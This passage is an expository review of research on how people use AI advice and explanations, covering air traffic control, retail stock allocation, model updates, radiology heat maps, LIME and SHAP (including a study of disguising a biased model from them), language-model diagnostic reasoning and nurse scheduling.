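The method suits factual gaps, such as the closed airspace, better than differences in preference. A controller who wants ten miles between aircraft when the tool aims for seven has not necessarily made a mistake. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for this, suggesting that the person could respond to an explanation by asking to change the program's model instead of her own.

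### What matching can cost

A tool that imitates a controller's habits may discard better solutions. Westin, Borst and Hilburn acknowledge that matching a controller's choice does not indicate how good the decision is and will sometimes reproduce human errors. Westin also raises the ethical concern that a matching system can influence trust regardless of how well it performs. A controller could trust a poor tool because it makes the same choices she does.

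The results of these experiments don't include how much flying distance or time the controllers would have saved by following different advice, so the efficiency lost through matching is unknown. MAHALO's optimized advice was optimal only under the settings its designers chose. The target separations were 6.6 and 7.7 nautical miles in Italy and more than ten in Sweden, where many controllers reduced the distance. Their changes may have been improvements, since a wider gap usually requires a longer detour.

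Matching advice to each controller's style can also make teamwork harder. When one controller hands traffic to another, the second has to understand what the first was doing and why. Westin and colleagues note that this is easier if everyone works in a similar way, which is an argument against personalizing the advice.

The researchers propose that a new tool should at first closely match controllers' own solutions, so that they use it enough to develop trust, and then gradually offer different ones. The early trust may rest on familiarity, which the later advice would lack. Controllers would then need another way to judge the advice, perhaps through reasons or evidence of the tool's performance. The researchers have not tested this gradual change.

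The MAHALO researchers suggest a compromise in which each controller sets a few preferences, such as the distance between aircraft, and the software finds the best solution within them. This would remove one common source of disagreement while still letting the software search for better routes. The Mars planners lacked a similar option in MAPGEN, which could not accept many of the scientists' preferences.

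### What the European regulator proposes

As of September 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had proposed rules on explainability but not adopted them. EASA (2026) describes transparency and explainability as the information that users, organizations and authorities need to understand a system's purpose, limitations, assumptions and outputs. It adds that the level of explanation "should be fit for the safety and operational context". This wording doesn't require a full rationale for every decision.

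The agency distinguishes between AI that helps people make decisions (level 1), AI that makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight (level 2), and advanced automation with little or no human intervention in real time (level 3). A conflict tool that waits for the controller's approval seems to belong to level 1, while one that acts unless she vetoes it seems closer to level 2. The Shannon experiment included both arrangements, and the researchers found no difference between them, perhaps because controllers rarely let the 15 seconds run out.

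EASA published its proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA presents them as a response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability and human oversight among the topics they cover. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, this first proposal sets general standards for systems that assist or cooperate with people. A second proposal will apply those standards to individual areas of aviation. Public comments on the first closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September.

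Separately, EASA publishes guidance in a series of concept papers. The March 2024 edition covers levels 1 and 2 and develops the agency's approach to explainability. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which extends the guidance to level 3 and to more techniques, including reinforcement learning, which MAHALO used to generate its optimized advice. Comments were due by August 12.

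EASA also warns that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It advises authorities to ask developers how they have handled explanations, training and the ability to override the system, and whether their expected role for the operator is realistic. For a conflict tool, that would include asking whether a controller has time to read an explanation before having to respond.

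## Retail staff given a better model they could not inspect

In a field experiment at Tapestry, the New York company behind the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade, staff accepted more advice from a complex model that they could not follow than from a simple one that they could. Companies can often choose either kind of model to advise their staff, and designers have usually assumed that staff will accept more advice from the simple one.

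Tapestry's allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. A store that gets too few runs out and loses sales, while one that gets too many is left with unsold stock. Software recommends a quantity, which the allocator can accept or overrule.

### Two models for stocking stores

DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) compared an interpretable model with a black-box model in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*. Brown describes the design in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. For half of their decisions, allocators received advice from the interpretable model, which took a weighted average of sales over the previous three weeks. For the other half, the advice came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales and information such as promotions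 and holidays. Both models made recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' first judgments.

An invented example shows how easy the interpretable model was to follow. Suppose a store sold 10, 20 and then 30 handbags in the last three weeks, and the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The model's forecast is

0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 30 = 23.

An allocator can repeat this sum and see why the forecast is lower than last week's sales, but she cannot do this with a model that learned its patterns from 16 weeks of data.

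When allocators felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted more recommendations from the black-box model than from the interpretable one, and performed better with it. DeStefano and colleagues say the two models performed similarly, so they attribute the difference to how the allocators used the advice. When allocators overruled the interpretable model, stores ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and took in less revenue. Brown reports the direction of these effects but not their size, the number of decisions or the acceptance rates, which makes it hard to judge how much the difference was worth to the company.

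Brown writes that the allocators trusted the black-box model more, but they may have accepted its recommendations only because they saw no way to argue with them.

### Confident corrections and respected colleagues

To find out why the allocators behaved this way, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten allocators, two managers and two developers. They concluded that there were two reasons.

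They call one of these "overconfident troubleshooting". When the interpretable model recommended a surprising quantity, allocators examined its reasoning and made up stories to connect the inputs with the result. The allocators overestimated how well they understood the causes of demand, and overruled the model. In the handbag example, one allocator might see sales of 10, 20 and 30 as the start of a trend and send 40 bags. Another might attribute the 30 to one busy weekend and send 15. Both would understand the formula perfectly, but it contains no information about which story is true.

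The other was "social proofing". The allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the black-box model. Since they could not check the model's reasoning, they relied on the judgment of people who knew the work as well as they did. By contrast, the rover planners who avoided MAPGEN's fully automatic plans had to convince their colleagues of a plan they found hard to explain.

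DeStefano and colleagues attribute the higher acceptance to the combination of the two. The interviews make this plausible, but people often cannot say accurately why they accepted advice, and only ten of the interviewees made the decisions in question.

### What else differed between the models

Besides being harder to understand, the black-box model had more information, and only that model had the support of the allocators' colleagues. The experiment therefore can't show how much each difference contributed to the results.

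The extra information could explain part of the result. An allocator who knew that a promotion would start on Monday had good reason to raise the three-week average, which did not account for promotions. If she made the same correction to the black-box model's recommendation, she might count the promotion twice. So she could reasonably have overruled the interpretable model more often, even without seeing its formula. The models' similar performance does not rule this out, because two models can be equally accurate on average and wrong in different cases. But if allocators had overruled the interpretable model only for reasons like this, sales should have risen, and they fell.

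Colleagues' support can also influence people when no black box is involved. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of 39 papers in the journal *Management Science*, describes an experiment by Greiner and colleagues in which people estimating Airbnb prices used an algorithm's advice more when the researchers presented it as incorporating human expertise. In a field study by Liu and colleagues, ride-hailing drivers were less likely to follow advice about where to go if other drivers were doing something else.

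Tapestry's result is therefore good evidence that staff can reject a model they understand and do worse as a result, but weak evidence that hiding a model's workings improves decisions. To test whether hiding them helps, researchers would have to give all staff recommendations from the same model, show its workings to only half of them, and separately vary whether staff knew that colleagues had helped build it.

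### When staff are right to overrule

Overruling a model can also be profitable. The special issue includes a large field experiment by Kesavan and colleagues at a US car parts chain. Letting people adjust the forecasts that went into the inventory software raised profits by 4.92% on average. The adjustments helped most with high-margin products, products with little sales history and products from large suppliers. People may know things about a new product that its short sales record does not show.

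It is hard to know when such knowledge should count. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people tend to take a fixed weighted average of their own forecast and the algorithm's, whatever the reason for the difference. Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 and an employee expects 140, so she settles on 120. That is probably too low if she expects more because of a street festival that the algorithm has no data on, but probably too high if her reason is a promotion that the algorithm has already counted.

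In these experiments, telling people which inputs the algorithm used helped them decide when to depart from its advice. A list of inputs is much less than a full rationale, and it gives an overconfident employee less material for inventing explanations than a formula does, though nobody has compared the two on allocators.

Staff may stop following a model even after it does well in a trial. IESE, a business school, describes software that recommended clearance prices at the fashion chain Zara. In a pilot, managers who followed its advice raised clearance revenue by almost 6%. Zara then introduced the software worldwide, but managers started to ignore its advice.

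### The same predictions, with and without the formula

The Tapestry experiment could not separate the effect of seeing a model's workings from the effect of using a different model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) separated these effects by giving everyone identical predictions. In its four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side.

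The model calculated each price by multiplying features of the apartment by fixed amounts and adding the results. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while the other used eight features. All participants saw the eight features of each apartment and the model's prediction, but only some saw the formula. The researchers chose apartments for which the two versions gave the same rounded prediction, apart from one unusual case.

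In the first experiment, 1,250 people practiced on ten apartments, seeing the true price after each, and then judged twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The gap between their guess and the model's prediction measures how poorly they understood the model, and the gap between their own estimate and the prediction measures how far they departed from its advice.

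People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, so the formula did help them understand the model. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied their model's predictions.

The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a large mistake. One, invented by the researchers, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who had seen the formula corrected this prediction less than people who had not. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who had seen the formula also made less accurate estimates for this one, and people with no model did best.

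The formula may have been little help here because its arithmetic was correct. A participant could confirm that three bathrooms added $1,050,000, but the mistake came from something the formula left out. To find it, she had to consider whether anyone would pay that much for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment.

A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, produced nearly the same results. In the third, participants estimated all twelve prices before they saw the model. They then relied about equally on the clear two-feature model and the black-box eight-feature one, but those who saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that too much detail had distracted people from the odd apartments, and that estimating first had made them pay attention. In the fourth experiment, they gave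 some participants a note pointing out the unusual combination of rooms, which almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the formula.

This supports the idea of information overload, as does the finding that people who saw the eight-feature formula did worst on ordinary apartments. It also suggests that pointing out a case where the model is likely to fail, as the note did, is more useful than explaining how the model works.

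On ordinary apartments, people who saw the eight-feature formula also departed further from the model's good advice than the other groups did. People who saw the two-feature formula departed from it no more than those who saw the eight-feature black box. Tapestry's three-week average was closer to the two-feature formula, so these experiments slightly weaken the case that allocators overruled the average just because they could see how it worked. But the apartment participants had no expertise to defend, whereas experienced allocators had many more theories about why a product sells and may have been more tempted to use them.

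### A more accurate update that makes the team worse

People who cannot see a model's reasons can still learn from experience when to rely on it, but an update can make that experience misleading. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes an imaginary doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a model that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor does not know this and may follow bad advice that the old model would not have given.

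To measure the problem, Bansal and colleagues define the compatibility of an update as the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right:

C = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model gets right).

Suppose the old model is right in 80 of 100 cases and the new one in 90, but the new one is wrong in 8 cases that the old one got right. Both are right in 72 cases, so C = 72/80 = 0.9. The new model is also right in 18 of the 20 cases that the old one got wrong.

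Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of updates with an online game. Workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from a program called Marvin. They earned 4 cents for accepting right advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could also pass the object to a tool that was always right, but they earned nothing for doing so. At first, Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who accepted all its advice would break even. To earn money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

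With these payments, the 100 cases above work out as follows for an operator who had learned exactly where the old model failed and used the tool in those 20 cases:

| | Advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Right decisions | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80 | 0 | 100 | $3.20 |
| New model, old habits | 80 | 8 | 92 | $1.60 |
| New model, accepts everything | 100 | 10 | 90 | $2.00 |
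| New model, has learned its mistakes | 90 | 0 | 100 | $3.60 |

The model improves by ten percentage points, but the operator's earnings fall by half until she changes her habits. The loss depends on where the new mistakes occur. If she had never trusted the old model in those eight cases, those mistakes would have cost her nothing.

The game had a similar result. After 75 of 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Workers earned more when the update introduced no new mistakes, but when it introduced mistakes where Marvin had been reliable, they earned less than with no update because they had to relearn when to trust it. The task was deliberately unfamiliar to the workers, so the experiment does not show how quickly an expert would notice the new mistakes.

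Bansal and colleagues also checked how compatible ordinary updates are. They trained models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Average compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. In the worst case, the updated model predicted hospital deaths better overall but failed in 60% of the cases its predecessor had got right. A model trained on only 200 examples leaves a lot of room for change, so updates to a mature product may be less disruptive.

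Developers can reduce the problem during training. A model normally learns by minimizing a penalty L for its mistakes. Bansal and colleagues add a second penalty that applies only where the old model was right:

L<sub>c</sub> = L + λD,

where D equals L in those cases and zero in all others. If λ is 1, a new mistake counts twice as much as a mistake the old model also made. In their tests, developers could gain some compatibility at little cost in accuracy, but a high level of compatibility cost more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to individual users, who may see different kinds of cases and so suffer from different mistakes.

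### What an explanation of the change could repair

Bansal and colleagues suggest that explanations could help users understand how a model has changed, but did not test this. In the worked example, a good explanation could at best raise the operator's earnings from $1.60 to $3.60 straight away, without the costly mistakes she would otherwise have to learn from.

If the developer announces only that accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%, the operator might accept every recommendation and earn $2.00, still less than before the update. She also needs to know which kinds of cases the eight new mistakes occur in. The developer could look for these mistakes by running both models on cases with known answers, then describe what the failures have in common, for instance that the new model is less reliable for elderly patients. This works only if the failures share a feature that the operator can see,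 since a short description can't cover scattered failures.

A rationale for each new recommendation would be less useful, because it would not show that the old model would have advised something else. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to see how a model's reasoning has changed. When an updated model gives different advice about a similar case, users cannot tell whether the model has improved or got worse. The paper argues that this also slows their adjustment to the new model. A contrastive explanation could show what had changed, but the operator would still have to judge which version was right.

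An explanation also cannot restore the right answers that were lost in the update. In the game, the operator could pass the eight cases to a perfect tool, but a doctor would have to decide them herself. If she were right half the time, she would still get four wrong.

Users of language models may also have to relearn a system after it changes. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) reports that 246 people who moved from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to its successor, GPT-4, had settled into similar ways of phrasing their requests with the old model, but after the switch varied their wording about as much as new users do. This may reflect curiosity as well as difficulty, and it does not show that their results got worse.

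*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about new models, recommends keeping established models available during a transition where possible. Operators could then give both models the same cases and see where the advice had changed. In the worked example, if each case has only two possible answers, the models disagree in 26 cases, but only eight of these are among the 80 where the operator used to accept the advice. If she used the tool for those eight as well as her usual 20, she would make no mistakes and earn $2.88, without knowing either model's reasons.

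## Hospital staff and explanations of machine advice

Many hospitals use diagnostic programs that mark a spot on a scan or display a number without giving reasons, and the doctor decides what to do with the result. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, describe how radiologists handled three such programs at a large US teaching hospital they call Urbanside. They watched 40 radiologists for more than 500 hours over ten months and recorded over 1,000 diagnoses.

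All three programs were black-box models. According to published studies, each performed about as well as radiologists. The radiologists had to form their own opinion before looking at the program's result, and the two differed in most cases.

| Department | What the program displayed | What radiologists could check it against | What they usually did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest (lung cancer) | Circles around possible nodules | Detailed CT scans, often with earlier ones | Examined each circle and often revised their diagnosis |
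| Breast (cancer) | Shapes around areas it classified as malignant | Mammograms, earlier images and sometimes ultrasound | Glanced at the marks and dismissed them |
| Pediatric (bone age) | An age in years and months | One X-ray of the hand and a book of standard images | Looked at the same images again and kept their own estimate |

### How chest radiologists questioned the program

A CT scan of the chest can show hundreds of small white circles, most of them normal tissue or bone. When the program marked one that a radiologist had passed over, she zoomed in, changed the contrast and scrolled through the neighboring slices. A blood vessel continues from slice to slice, while a nodule ends abruptly. She also checked earlier scans to see whether the spot had grown. One radiologist saw three marks he had not expected, added two of them to his diagnosis and rejected the third. When the program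 failed to load one afternoon, another radiologist called the technician and put the case aside until she learned that the service was down.

Lebovitz and colleagues call these checks "AI interrogation practices". The checks gave the radiologists a justification without an explanation. A radiologist could find out whether the circled spot was a nodule, which was enough for her diagnosis, but not why the program had circled it.

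Breast radiologists saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. The program often flagged harmless calcium deposits, and one radiologist said of its results, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it". The kind of help offered may also have mattered. Chest radiologists worried most about missing a nodule, so a circle around a possible one was useful. Breast radiologists had more trouble judging whether an abnormality was malignant than finding it, and an unexplained mark helped little with that judgment.

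Pediatric radiologists had almost nothing to check the program's estimates against. One of them put a child's bone age at eight or nine, then saw that the program's estimate was closer to ten. She went back to the X-ray and the book to find out why, learned nothing new and kept her estimate. She and a colleague wondered whether the program relied on the wrist bones, which she trusted less than the fingers. An explanation could have told them, and they had no other way to find out. The program's underlying method could produce maps of the areas that most affected its result, but the hospital had not installed that feature.

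A leader of AI research at Urbanside told Lebovitz and colleagues that explanations were unnecessary as long as users could see that a tool performed well. The philosopher Alex John London has defended this view with examples from medicine. But good published results did not persuade two of the three departments to use their programs. The researchers did not have the patients' long-term results, so they could not tell whether the radiologists who ignored the advice made worse diagnoses. Because none of the programs gave reasons, the study also cannot show whether reasons would have changed anyone's mind.

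### How LIME and SHAP explain a prediction

Unlike MYCIN, a neural network has no rules to display, so developers add post-hoc explanations, often feature attributions. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes two popular methods that work on almost any model because they only feed it inputs and record its outputs.

To explain a prediction about one patient, LIME makes many altered copies of her record, for example with a different age or blood pressure. It runs the black-box model on each copy, then looks for a simple weighted sum of the inputs that gives similar results. It chooses the formula g that minimizes

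Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² π(x′) + Ω(g).

Here f(x′) is the black-box model's output for an altered copy x′, and g(x′) is the simple formula's output for the same copy. The weight π(x′) is larger for copies that closely resemble the patient, and Ω(g) penalizes the use of many inputs. The weights in the finished formula are the explanation, which describes how the model behaves for patients like this one and may be wrong for others.

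SHAP uses an idea from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. It measures how the prediction changes when the model receives each input. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP substitutes values from other patients.

Suppose a model uses temperature and blood oxygen to estimate the risk of pneumonia. In this invented example, the patient has a fever and low oxygen:

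| Inputs taken from the patient | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Temperature only | 20% |
| Oxygen only | 30% |
| Both | 60% |

The effect of the fever depends on the order. If SHAP adds temperature first, the risk rises by 10 points, from 10% to 20%. If it adds temperature after oxygen, the risk rises by 30 points, from 30% to 60%. SHAP takes the average over both orders:

temperature: ½(20 − 10) + ½(60 − 30) = 20 points

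oxygen: ½(30 − 10) + ½(60 − 20) = 30 points

The two values add up to 50 points, the difference between the patient's risk of 60% and the starting risk of 10%. SHAP values always add up this way. With 20 inputs, there are more than a million combinations to try, so in practice the software estimates the values from a sample.

A physician who sees the SHAP values "temperature +20, oxygen +30" knows which input contributed more to the model's risk estimate. She cannot see that the fever raised the estimate three times as much with the low oxygen reading included as without it. She also cannot tell whether the model was right to raise the estimate at all, because SHAP values contain no medical justification.

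### Heat maps and whether they depend on the model

Developers often display feature attributions for a scan as a heat map, which colors the parts of the image that most affected the result. The simplest kind uses the gradient ∂S/∂x, which measures how much the model's score S for a diagnosis would change if a pixel x became slightly brighter or darker. GradCAM works with larger regions instead of single pixels, and SmoothGrad averages the maps of several slightly noisy copies of the image.

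A heat map shows which area of an image influenced the model's output, but not which feature in that area did. If the map highlights the left lung of a patient with pneumonia, a physician may assume the model responded to the same cloudy patch she noticed, but it could equally have responded to something else there.

Some heat maps do not depend on what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several methods by replacing a model's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This erases what the model has learned, so a faithful heat map should change. Maps made with the gradient and with GradCAM did change, but maps made with Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomized.

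The researchers also trained models on images with shuffled labels, so the models could only memorize meaningless answers. If a heat map looks the same after a model is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses. Again, some methods still produced reasonable-looking maps. These resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model. On a chest X-ray, such a map might neatly outline the lungs and convince a physician while containing no information about the diagnosis.

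*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the images. It used pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. With these pictures, Guided Backpropagation passed the test too, and its maps highlighted the right object. The original failures may therefore be due as much to the test images as to the method. Passing shows only that a map depends on the model. Researchers usually can't check whether the map is accurate, because they have no correct map to compare it with.

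### Making a biased model look innocent

Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can control what LIME and SHAP report. Both methods question the model about altered copies of real records, and many of these copies look unlike any real person. The researchers trained a second program to recognize them, then built a combined model e:

- e(x) = f(x) if the record x looks real
- e(x) = ψ(x) if x looks like an altered copy

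The biased model f makes the decisions about real people, but LIME and SHAP mostly test ψ, which uses only a harmless input.

In one test, the researchers used records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. Their biased model predicted that every African American defendant would reoffend and that nobody else would. For one defendant, LIME at first gave race a weight of −0.42 and every other input a weight of zero. After the researchers disguised the model, LIME gave race a weight of zero and the harmless input a weight of 0.42. LIME ranked the harmless input first for every defendant in the test set, although the disguised model still made the same decisions about real defendants.

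The disguise worked less well against SHAP. It removed race as the top-ranked feature in SHAP's explanations for 84% of defendants when ψ used one harmless input, and for 67% when ψ used two. The model disguised against SHAP also matched the biased model's decisions in only 91% of real cases, so hiding the bias changed some decisions.

This attack shows that a hospital cannot rule out bias in a purchased program by checking that race is missing from the LIME explanations. The attack requires a developer who wants to deceive, so it does not show that explanations of honestly built models are wrong. A simpler check, counting the model's decisions by race, would have exposed the bias because the model still discriminated against real people.

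### Clinicians shown advice from a biased model

A faithful explanation can reveal a fault only if the reader recognizes the fault. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

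Each clinician was meant to assess two patients without advice and six with it. The advice came from a normal model for three of the six and from a deliberately biased model for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see only the predictions.

| Advice | Accuracy | Change from no advice, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
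|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | |
| Normal model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Normal model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased advice did much more harm than the normal advice did good. Heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost, and this difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). The maps may have helped somewhat, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians worse off than with no advice. With the normal model, heat maps added 1.5 points, which could also be due to chance.

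One of the biased models rated patients aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of this model's heat maps. It highlights the bones instead of the lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it. Jabbour says there that a clinician has to understand "what the explanation is communicating".

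In this example, the heat map contained evidence of the fault, but to use it, a clinician had to notice the highlighted bones, work out that the model was responding to age, and discount its advice. A one-sentence warning that the estimate depended mainly on the patient's age would have saved her most of that work. The researchers did not test such a warning, but in the apartment-price experiments, a note pointing out the unusual rooms helped people more than the model's formula did.

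Heat maps added little for specialists either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with SmoothGrad heat maps as well. Only the first increase was statistically significant. In another study in the review, 97 clinicians rated GradCAM heat maps highly for clarity and trust, but these ratings don't measure whether the maps improve diagnoses. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

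### Written reasons for a diagnosis

Language models can give their reasons in sentences, which may be easier to use than colored pixels. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists were asked to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and one or more scans. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4, by then an old model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought).

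| | Diagnosis only | Five possible diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working alone, in percentage points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Right diagnoses that radiologists followed | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges arise because Spitzer and colleagues counted cases separately depending on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. Only the group given step-by-step reasoning did significantly better than radiologists working alone, and it also beat the diagnosis-only group by 7.2 points.

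Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to identify and correct GPT-4's mistakes, but the last row of the table gives little support for this. Radiologists who read the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any of it. They followed right diagnoses more often, so the reasoning seems mainly to have reduced under-reliance. They did accept wrong advice far less often than radiologists who saw the list of five, perhaps because a long list gave the impression that it covered every possibility.

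The step-by-step group also received more accurate advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason improved its answers. The researchers tried to remove this advantage in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right, the reasoning still showed a benefit. But when they compared only cases in which all three forms of advice were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. The second comparison is fairer but leaves out many of the cases where advice could have made a difference.

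The radiologists in every group were less accurate than GPT-4 alone, so they could have improved simply by following it more often. Their improvement also does not show that the text was a faithful explanation, because a persuasive argument for a correct diagnosis could have the same effect.

### Nurse managers who looked less at the schedule

Hospitals also use software to plan shifts. In October 2026, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues reported a test of a scheduling program in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*. The participants were 16 staff at a German hospital, including 12 ward managers or their assistants and four nurses. The program suggested changes to a month's schedule, such as giving a nurse a day off when it predicted too many staff on her shift.

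The program calculates a penalty for every shift with too many or too few staff and for every broken rule, such as a nurse working more than five days in a row. It then looks for single changes that reduce the total. Its explanation names the part of the penalty that the change reduces most, for example "reduction of overstaffing". This explanation is very short but faithful, and the program doesn't need a separate method like SHAP to produce it.

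Each participant judged six suggestions with explanations and six without, in random order, while wearing glasses that tracked their eye movements.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, out of six | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in their decisions (1–7) | 5.69 | 5.75 |
| Share of viewing time spent on the suggestions (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of viewing time spent on the schedule (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |

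In interviews, 11 participants called the explanations meaningful and useful, and five said they were more willing to act on the advice. But participants did not accept more of it, and their questionnaire scores for trust did not change. They spent a smaller share of their time looking at the schedule, where they could have checked whether a change made sense. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the explanation reassured participants and partly replaced this checking. They compare this to older findings that people agree more readily to a request if it comes with a reason, even an empty one.

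The evidence for this is thin. When one area of a screen has more text, people who read it spend a smaller share of their time elsewhere, even if they check as carefully as before. The average time spent on the schedule fell from 124 to 104 seconds, but the researchers do not treat this as a reliable change. Three participants did not notice the explanations. The study also did not classify suggestions as right or wrong, so it cannot show whether less checking led to worse schedules.

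Information about uncertainty was less welcome. In another part of the study, the program predicted how many staff each shift would need, and one version added a shaded band that was wider when the prediction was less certain. Many participants thought the day with the highest peak was the most uncertain, even after reading an explanation of the band. Their average confidence fell from 5.0 to 3.9. One manager who understood the band still asked what she was supposed to do with it. Another suggested keeping extra staff in reserve on uncertain days.

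The participants wanted a person to check every schedule, partly because colleagues had many personal wishes that the program had no data on. Planners of the Mars rovers had the same problem with MAPGEN. A note about overstaffing accurately describes the program's calculation, but a manager cannot learn from it that the nurse has asked to work that day.

Some staff may value explanations more in daily use than in a short test. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shia and colleagues of a scheduling system that 156 nurses used. Nurses who engaged more with its SHAP explanations were more satisfied, but this may be because nurses who already liked the system spent more time exploring it.

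### Replacing the black box

In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that hospitals and courts should stop trying to explain black-box models and use interpretable models instead. She considers post-hoc explanations unreliable because, as Slack and colleagues summarize her argument, they may be unfaithful to the model and describe correlations instead of its computation.

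Suppose a simple formula explains a black-box model and agrees with it in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, the explanation is wrong about the model, and a clinician cannot tell which cases these are. If the formula always agreed with the model, the hospital could use the formula instead of the black box.

An interpretable model would have made the bias in Jabbour's experiment easier to see. If a risk score adds four points toward pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, a physician can read that rule and object to it before anyone uses the score, rather than having to infer the bias from highlighted bones on an X-ray.

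But she still has to recognize that the line is a problem. In the apartment-price experiments, people who saw the model's formula were worse at correcting its largest mistakes. Slack and colleagues also cite legal scholars and computer scientists who point out that even a completely transparent model can hide bias in related inputs. A score that doesn't include race might use a patient's postal code, which can closely substitute for race.

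Critics also object that interpretable models may be less accurate. If a black-box model is right in 90 of 100 cases and an interpretable model in 85, clinicians would have to use the interpretable model well enough to make up the five-case difference. Rudin denies that this loss is inevitable. She argues that well-made interpretable models often match black boxes when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or number of previous admissions. A hospital can check this by testing both kinds of model on the same patients before it buys either.

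Programs that read images are harder to make interpretable. An X-ray can consist of millions of brightness values, and a formula that weighted each one would be no easier to follow than a neural network. Many medical image programs, including all three at Urbanside, therefore use neural networks. A developer could still make part of such a program interpretable.

For bone age, one network could estimate the age of the finger bones and another that of the wrist bones, and a simple formula could combine them. In an invented example, the fingers look nine years old and the wrist 11. With equal weights, the result is

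0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 11 = 10 years.

A radiologist who trusts the fingers more might give them a weight of 0.8 and the wrist 0.2, which gives 9.4 years. She would then know that her weighting of the wrist differs from the program's, which is what the pediatric radiologists at Urbanside wanted to find out. The two networks would still be black boxes, and the combined program might be less accurate than a single network that used the whole hand.

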